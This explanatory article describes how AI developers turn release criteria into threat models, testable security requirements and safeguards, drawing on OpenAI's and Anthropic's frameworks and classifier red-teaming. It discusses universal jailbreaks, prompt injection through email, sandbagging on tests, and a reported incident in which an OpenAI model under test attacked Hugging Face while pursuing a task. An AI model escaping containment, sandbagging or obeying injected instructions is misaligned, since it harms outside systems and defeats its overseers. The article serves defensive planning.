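# How AI release criteria set security requirements and decide which safeguards are built

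## Release criteria, security requirements and safeguards

A release criterion is a condition that an AI system must meet before its developer takes a specified step, such as training it further, using it internally or releasing it to customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable general-purpose models, publish these criteria in documents they call safety or preparedness frameworks. Companies that build products on another company's model also need criteria, though they are usually concerned with risks such as leaked customer records rather than weapons.

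Most release criteria describe a harm that must not happen, but engineers need more detail than that to build safeguards. Somebody has to work out who might cause the harm and how, write down what the system must prevent, build safeguards that prevent it, and measure whether they work. A board can agree on a criterion before any of this is done.

### From criterion to decision

That work starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause the harm, with what resources and by which steps. The developer uses it to write security requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must prevent, detect or limit, against which attacker or failure, and to what degree. A safeguard is any technical or operational measure that helps meet a requirement, such as a refusal, a filter, an access rule, or a sandbox, which is a closed computing environment that restricts what a program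 can reach. Testers check whether each safeguard reaches its efficacy threshold, the measured level of performance that counts as sufficient. Whoever has authority over the release must decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains even when every safeguard works.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes nearly the same process. Staff identify the plausible ways the proposed deployment could lead to a severe harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. They collect the results in a Safeguards Report, which an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews. The panel makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework has no separate step for writing requirements. The closest equivalent is what OpenAI calls a claim, such as that malicious users cannot get dangerous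 help from the model because it refuses and resists attempts to bypass the refusal. The framework lists ways to test such claims but doesn't set passing scores, which have to come from elsewhere.

### A worked example

One release criterion is that a model must not give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. OpenAI has a similar criterion, in which a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background and the model is compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's framework uses it as a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards. A model that reaches the threshold can therefore still be released if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

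*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a novice would need to build the weapon, since nobody can test the criterion by letting novices try. The novice must get accurate information reliably, because he lacks the expertise to spot a wrong answer. He needs help with the vast majority of his questions, because the process has many steps. The answers must also be detailed and specific, because general textbook knowledge is not enough for the laboratory work.

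That threat model narrows the problem. Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the novice needs a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use, so the novice needs a universal jailbreak, which works across most questions in the field and produces detailed answers. Anthropic follows the same order when describing its safeguards, from the threat actor to the universal jailbreak to the plan for stopping it.

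The security requirement can now be that no universal jailbreak gets detailed weapons information out of the system, which testers can check. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, chose ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as successful if it got all ten answered with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. They also required that the safeguard stay cheap to run and fast, and that it not block many legitimate users. Without this second requirement, a filter could pass by blocking every question about chemistry.

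As a safeguard, the team built two classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs, outputs or activity as allowed or not. One checked the user's message. The other checked the answer as the main model produced it, and could cut it off partway through. The team trained both on artificial examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and restricted topics. If the threat model changes, the developer can revise the list and retrain the classifiers.

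The next step was red-teaming, in which people or models try to make a safeguard fail. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no attacker had met the standard for all ten questions. When the team required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no attacker succeeded on more than six.

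This early version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons information, was much more practical to run. It raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. In automated tests, it also blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But it was the early version that withstood human attackers, so the paper does not show a single system that both withstands them and is practical to run.

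*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming no attack got all eight target questions answered in detail comparable to an undefended model. The bounty programme for an intermediate version also found no universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A requirement of "no universal jailbreak" that doesn't specify who is attacking, and how hard, can therefore be met by a system that other attackers can break.

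The decision-maker still has to weigh the residual risk. Red-teamers in the 2025 tests extracted some harmful information, but the requirement allowed this because a novice needs nearly every step. A developer that is also worried about a trained biologist who lacks only one step needs another requirement, and quite possibly another safeguard.

### Four things that security protects

The biological example concerns one meaning of "security". The word has at least four meanings in this field, and people often don't say which one they intend.

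In its narrowest sense, security means protecting the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft. The classifiers in the example are separate from the weights, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) therefore pairs measures that make the model harder to misuse with measures that keep its weights from being stolen. Anthropic calls the first "deployment measures" and reserves the term "security controls" for the second. These security controls are much like ordinary corporate security measures, such as strict limits on who can reach the files, strong authentication, encryption and separated networks.

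Security can also mean protecting the world from people who misuse the model. Such a user may have a valid account and never break into anything, so a team that watches only for intruders would miss the misuse. Safeguards against it include classifiers, refusals, identity checks, bans, and monitoring that catches a pattern of requests over time.

A third meaning concerns the model's own actions. Many models now work as agents, which run programs, use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one. An agent can damage outside systems or its developer's own, even without a malicious user. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model was trying to complete a task at the time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The relevant safeguards limit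 what an agent can reach, record what it does and stop it when it exceeds its permissions.

This risk also begins before customers can misuse a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, the developer's staff and systems use the model before or without public release. A criterion that applies only on launch day cannot prevent harm that a model might do during testing.

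The fourth meaning is the most familiar to companies that build products. An attacker manipulates the model to get the product's data or trigger actions the attacker has no right to. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. Suppose an assistant reads a customer's incoming email and can also send messages. A stranger could send an email that instructs it to forward the customer's files. Here the model is the route to the asset, and a sensible requirement would limit what it can send, and to whom, even when the injection succeeds.

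These categories partly overlap. OpenAI, for instance, puts harm by an autonomous model under one heading, whether the cause is the model's own misaligned behaviour or subversion by an adversary, and a good sandbox helps with both. The threat models and tests still differ.

### Where the practice comes from

Software companies worked out most of this sequence before AI developers needed it. In secure development, a team models threats and sets security requirements while the design is still easy to change, then holds back the release if serious flaws remain. The US standards agency NIST codified such practices in its Secure Software Development Framework.

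In 2023 the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA, applied the approach to AI in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from sixteen other countries joined them as partners, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the contributors. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. They place threat modelling in the design stage and a release condition in the deployment stage: providers should release a model or application only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as red-teaming.

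The NCSC and CISA guidelines are mainly for organisations that host a model or use one through another company's interface, so they are strongest on protecting systems and data from attackers. Their recommendations include restricting the actions that an AI component can trigger and treating imported models as untrusted code. They leave safety testing out of scope and do not specify how much evaluation is enough, so a provider can take the order of work from them but has to set its own threshold for passing.

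Frontier developers' frameworks, which began to appear in 2023, tied safeguards to what a model can do. A UK government paper on frontier AI safety described the general approach, in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and are prepared to pause if those mitigations are missing. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy that year. An early version required two sets of protections once a model reached a certain level of ability with weapons, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

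The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated a model's risk before and after mitigation. The 2025 version stopped re-running the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on, which OpenAI now calls a "flawed approach". OpenAI assesses each safeguard separately instead, probably because a model that refuses plainly worded test questions will score low on them, which reveals little about how it would respond to someone determined to get an answer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

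### Why the order matters

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that a failure in one does not let the harm through. Sharma and colleagues rely on it when they combine two imperfect classifiers with the model's own refusals. But layers only help against a threat that has to pass through them, so a developer that skips most of this analysis and installs every safeguard it can afford may still add layers that don't address a given threat. Even excellent filters on a model's answers don't protect against misuse of a stolen copy of the weights, and a paying customer can still ask for help with a pathogen however well the weights are secured.

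Even a well-chosen safeguard can pass its own test while the system fails the requirement. During the 2025 red-teaming, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) reach the user afterwards. The classifier would have passed a test on its own, but the requirement concerned what the user could obtain, and only a test of the whole system could catch the error.

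Developers can reuse safeguards across releases and prepare new ones in advance. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, and it starts work on new ones when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Anthropic likewise prepared its stricter protections when its latest model did not yet require them. Reusing a safeguard is sensible as long as someone checks it against the new requirement, including the stage at which it has to work.

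The evaluation stage is easy to overlook. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, rightly warns that adversaries target different components at each phase. Its table of controls lists runtime monitoring for deployment and operation but not for development, where it places evaluation. This allocation is reasonable if the danger is an outsider attacking a live service, but it is poorly suited to cases where the model under evaluation is itself the source of the danger, as in the Hugging Face incident.

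OpenAI's safeguards showed a similar gap. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the company's assessment of its own work, and its published statement gives little evidence for checking it. If the assessment is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but had applied them to the released product and not to the model in testing from which the attack came. OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a frontier model uses tools.

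## What a release criterion demands, and by when

Most release criteria belong to one of four kinds. A capability trigger requires safeguards once a model reaches a described level of ability, so the team needs tests that can detect the ability and safeguards that are nearly ready when it appears. A residual-risk test limits the risk that may remain with the safeguards in place. OpenAI's version requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a team can pass it only with evidence of how well its safeguards work.

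Named security standards specify a level of protection, often by how strong an attacker the developer's systems should withstand, and the team has to build the controls for that level. Legal duties require a developer to publish its methods, justify its decisions or report incidents, so much of the work they create is documentation.

A single release can face several requirements at once. If a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, it reaches one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. OpenAI must then have certain security controls, show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release, and record its reasoning to meet its obligations in California and the European Union.

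### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets thresholds only for abilities that could plausibly cause severe harm. To set a threshold, OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021 and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

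Three areas passed these tests: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion did not, so OpenAI deals with it through usage rules and investigations. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on a separate list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information.

Each of the three areas has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

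| Area | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish with connected equipment and no human intervention | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
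| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
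| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Security controls |

The requirements at High differ because the harm arises in different ways. In biology, the main worry is a malicious user or a thief. In cybersecurity, the model itself is also a worry, because a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring and work for long periods without direction could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. In self-improvement, High is mainly an early warning. OpenAI wants to have invested substantially in safety research and security by that point, before a model gets near Critical.

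In all three areas, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

### When the safeguards are due

At High, OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops the model, but it needs misuse safeguards only before external release. This order makes sense for these two dangers because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, whereas outside users can't misuse the model until they have access.

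A release deadline works less well when the model's own actions are the danger. The cybersecurity threshold therefore requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment by an intermediate deadline, large-scale internal deployment. Even this may be too late, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was still being tested, and the High rule sets no explicit safeguard deadline that covers testing before large-scale internal use.

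At Critical, safeguards are due during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This also applies to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, so a team has to start work before it has the test result. But in April 2025 OpenAI hadn't written the Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It assigned that level to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity in September 2026. Under the 2025 text, someone must define what a Critical safeguard has to achieve before a team can build it, and development is supposed to stop in the meantime.

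OpenAI also applies the framework again after launch if it changes the conditions of a release enough that its earlier reports no longer fit, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or by publishing its weights. It does the same for an update that makes a model unexpectedly more capable, and for a significant new agent that only its staff use. A product team that adds a powerful tool to an approved model may therefore need a new assessment, even if the model hasn't changed.

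### When the remaining risk is low enough

OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize." Its Safety Advisory Group weighs the model's capability, the threat model, the evidence about the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already pose. The group can recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient.

If the safeguards are insufficient, the group can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. A model that fails the residual-risk test for the general public might still be acceptable for a small group of vetted customers, so the team can change who gets it without changing the filters.

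Leaving a number out of a release criterion has an advantage, since a fixed score could become meaningless as attackers change their methods. But it also makes the criterion very hard to build to. An engineer whose filter blocks 95% of known attacks can't tell from the criterion whether that is enough, and the people who decide on release can choose what counts as enough after they have seen the results.

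### How Anthropic's policy works

Anthropic originally relied on lists of required controls called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this arrangement in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

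Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can differ greatly from its own plans. One threshold in its policy concerns a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The policy's example is a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. For the industry, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, a security level defined by RAND, and safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass reliably. Anthropic does not promise SL4 in its own plan, which is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detection and response.

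Some of Anthropic's deadlines are calendar dates. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that it describes as public targets, not "hard commitments". In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to become at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined at finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September on its biological weapons classifiers. A dated goal gets work started before a capability test requires it, but a model could still become dangerous before the deadline.

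The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Because these reports aren't tied to launches, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It has 30 days to publish one after finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, so staff may already be using the model when the public learns of the risk.

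Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also organised around capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in more than vocabulary:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 |
| Harm in scope | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
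| Thresholds | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known types of chemical or biological weapon; new types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| Effect of reaching one | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | Anthropic carries out its own planned measures; it recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument for safety |
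| Timing | Before external release at High, during development at Critical | Dated goals, periodic Risk Reports, and extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Final decision | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model with strong hacking skills could cross a formal threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, unless those skills also made it capable of sabotage or of automating research. Anthropic does have a dedicated threshold for misaligned AI, a danger that OpenAI mostly handles through its cybersecurity and self-improvement thresholds and its research list.

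Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in certain situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must delay until it can make that argument or loses its significant lead.

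### What a named standard tells a team

Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about its security, and which attackers that argument should cover. This lets engineers adopt better controls as they appear, but gives them less guidance than a list would.

A standard's name can also stay the same while its scope changes. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. That may be right, but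 a team that knew only the name "ASL-3" would have missed the change.

Conventional standards are easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a security programme that follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 evaluations, a common form of independent audit. These are useful evidence that a company runs its security properly, but they don't show that it could stop a capable state from stealing the weights, which is the sort of question RAND's levels address.

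### Legal duties

Company frameworks predate most frontier AI law, and according to GovAI they served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Developers now have to satisfy both their own frameworks and the law. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to cover its obligations in California and the EU.

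The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with parts of the AI Act. The commitment that bears most directly on release is risk acceptance, under which a developer has to define an acceptable level of risk, decide whether its model stays within that level, and hold the model back if it doesn't.

OpenAI considers how likely and how large the harm would be, takes its safeguards into account, and allows a safety margin. If the residual risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further mitigation. If the risk is acceptable, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A team can use those conditions to decide what to build. For example, if the justification depends on attackers not having a reliable jailbreak, the team needs monitoring that would reveal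 one.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Each developer sets its own thresholds, but once it promises a safeguard in the framework, that safeguard is no longer entirely voluntary.

OpenAI's legal framework covers much smaller disasters than its Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count, although OpenAI's definition of severe harm involves thousands of people. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, even though OpenAI left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address manipulation than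 testing beforehand, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

For biology and cybersecurity, however, the top two of the legal framework's three risk tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. This saves work, because the same tests can serve both frameworks. It also means OpenAI uses thresholds designed around thousands of casualties to manage risks that start at about fifty. A model below High might still help someone cause harm on the smaller scale, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the same thresholds suit both scales.

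The legal framework requires less for internal use. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A developer that did only what it requires could leave models uncovered for much of their development.

### Judging whether a model has reached a threshold

A capability trigger is only as reliable as the test for that capability. Since refusals lower a model's scores, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may require a separate variant of the model. It also uses the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

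For biological weapons, the tests follow the stages from the initial idea through acquiring materials to releasing the weapon. They cover laboratory troubleshooting and whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order ingredients online.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If they are unclear, it can call for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies with human participants. A high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, because the tests measure proxies for the relevant ability.

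A model that scores just below the indicative score hasn't necessarily been cleared. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better prompts or build better tools around it. The model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's framework calls for a method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

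In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some tests in the policy's first year didn't use basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. Its first policy also required a safety margin, so that tests would detect danger well before further scaling took a model over a threshold. But some tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic couldn't predict it with confidence. In October 2024, the company replaced the fixed margin with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

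### Acting when nobody can rule a threshold out

That duty changed what happened to borderline models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that either was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had the ASL-3 safeguards. If the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had to apply the safeguards before deployment, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

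Claude Opus 4 was in this position when Anthropic launched it later that month. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it couldn't clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. The company treated the system as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. OpenAI has since said that it generally does this when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Engineers have to finish the safeguards for High before release whether the finding is precautionary or confirmed.

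Acting early makes sense when a missed danger could kill thousands of people and a false alarm mostly wastes money and causes inconvenience. But a biology filter can obstruct legitimate researchers, and a company that applies its strictest safeguards to every uncertain case has less attention left for the dangerous ones. Acting early also still requires somebody to judge when a threshold has been ruled out.

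In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case explaining how the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and how the company had reduced that risk. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 anyway. In doing so, it did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

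Anthropic clarified or revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold now covers two situations. In the first, AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

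Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient. Effective computing power then grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress. It also wouldn't count if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and left the overall pace unchanged.

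By November 2026, outside evidence suggested that Anthropic's models were close to the threshold. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the nonprofit METR found that the models' benchmark performance had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that figure uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

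Days later, Anthropic decided that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a regulatory filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two findings are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on expected as well as observed progress.

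The policy is less clear about what crossing this threshold requires. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models for misaligned behaviour, and submit its reports on this work to outside review. Its firmest obligations, including the commitment to delay when it has a clear lead, depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", meaning that it crosses the threshold. A finding about the company's overall pace doesn't identify such a model. Anthropic's engineers can start on the planned measures now, but someone still has to decide which model triggers the stricter obligations.

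## Writing security requirements that can be tested

OpenAI's criterion that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is too general for an engineer to know what to build or a tester to know what to try. To make it testable, a team names the harm, lists the ways it could happen, writes a requirement for each, and gives every requirement an owner and a test.

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity because it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. All the numbers in this example are invented.

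### From the harm to the requirement

"Severe harm from cyberattacks" is too broad to test. The team might narrow it to attackers using the model to shut down hospitals or power supplies for days, on a larger scale than they could without it. Testers can then use what attackers can do without the model as a baseline. Criminals already attack hospitals, and the developer's safeguards can only prevent the harm that its model adds.

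The team then lists the pathways to that harm. Each pathway has an actor, the actor's resources, a kind of access, and an asset that the actor wants to use, take or damage. The fictional team finds four:

- A criminal group with ordinary paid accounts looks for a jailbreak that will make the model carry out attacks.
- The same group splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over many accounts.
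- An employee, or someone using an employee's login, copies the model weights.
- The model breaks out of a test environment while trying to finish a task, and attacks an outside system.

Changing one element, such as the attacker, can create a new pathway. A foreign intelligence service has far more resources than a lone employee, so stopping it from stealing the weights would need a separate requirement. If the team decides that it can't yet stop an intelligence service, it should write that down. Otherwise, whoever approves the release may assume that the weights are safe from everyone.

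A pathway missing from the list gets no requirement, and therefore no safeguard or test. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the monitoring didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. The attack came from an evaluation, which was outside both priorities.

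For each pathway, the team writes a requirement that states the attacker, the property that must hold, how to measure it, the threshold for passing, and the deadline. "The model must resist jailbreaks" states only the property. A developer could pass it by testing against unmotivated volunteers for an afternoon, or by running the test a month after release. A better version is "Before external release, four professional hackers with ordinary accounts and 200 hours in total must fail to find a jailbreak that works on more than one of 20 attack tasks."

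The owner should have the authority and budget to fix a failure, because somebody who can only report it will have to persuade others to act while the launch date approaches. Someone else should run the test, since the owner has an obvious interest in passing. For the four pathways, the finished requirements might look like this:

| Attacker or failure | What must hold | Measure and threshold | Deadline | Owner | Test |
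|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group with ordinary accounts and 200 hours of expert work | The group can't make the model carry out attacks | Best jailbreak works on at most 1 of 20 attack tasks | External release | Head of misuse safeguards | Outside red team attacks the complete product |
| Same group, using up to 50 accounts | The developer spots the campaign and closes the accounts before the attack is ready | Staff stop at least 9 of 10 simulated campaigns within 24 hours of the first request | External release | Head of abuse investigations | Red team runs campaigns without warning the investigators |
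| One employee, or a thief with one employee's login | Nobody can copy the weights out of the company | 0 of 10 attempts succeed, and each sets off an alarm within 15 minutes | Before the model reaches High in training | Head of information security | Security testers start with a real employee's access |
| Model trying to finish a task in a sandbox | The model can't reach the internet, even if one barrier fails | 0 escapes in 500 runs | First test with tools | Head of research infrastructure | Testers disable one barrier at a time and tell the model to get out |

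The sandbox requirement must be met before large-scale internal use because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. OpenAI's High rule sets the same deadline. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development.

As in the biological example, the table also needs a requirement that protects legitimate users, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. For example, the team could require that the product refuse at most one in 200 requests from a sample of real defensive work.

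### How OpenAI selects safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three similar steps: identifying pathways to harm, identifying safeguards against them, and setting a measure and an efficacy threshold for each safeguard.

OpenAI treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate sources of harm, and offers a list of claims for each. Against malicious users, there are three:

- *Robustness*: users can't get the dangerous ability out of the model.
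- *Usage monitoring*: the developer catches or stops them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- *Trust-based access*: the people who get access won't use the model to cause the harm.

To argue that a model won't cause harm through misalignment, a team can claim that the model cannot act alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions which rule out the harm, that overseers will catch it if it misbehaves, or that the system gives it no means of causing harm. OpenAI requires a team to address every plausible known pathway to harm, but one of these claims can be enough for each pathway.

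The claim a developer chooses largely determines what it has to build. To claim robustness against the criminal group with ordinary accounts, it needs refusals and filters that survive a determined attack. If it claims trust-based access instead, it can leave the model more willing to help, but it has to verify customers' identities and stop banned users from returning under new names. A company that sells to ten security firms might well prefer trust-based access, but that approach wouldn't work for a free public chatbot.

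OpenAI also suggests measures for each claim. For robustness, one measure is how successful red-teamers are relative to the resources they used. For monitoring, the measures include how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak and how many accounts a red-teamer can create without detection. These are good measures because they can account for the attacker's effort, but the team still has to decide how many undetected accounts would be too many.

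By November 2026, OpenAI was also judging at each stage whether its combined protections were sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. Testing each safeguard separately can't show this.

### Starting from a stated requirement

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* puts the requirement first. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends that developers say what their safeguards must achieve before they describe the safeguards. Its five steps are:

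1. State the requirements.
2. Plan the safeguards.
3. Gather and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so.

The institute shows how to derive a requirement from an existing policy. If a company already prohibits users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with its model, the corresponding requirement is that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. This makes the developer responsible for prevention, so an attack that breaks the company's rule also means that the developer has failed its requirement.

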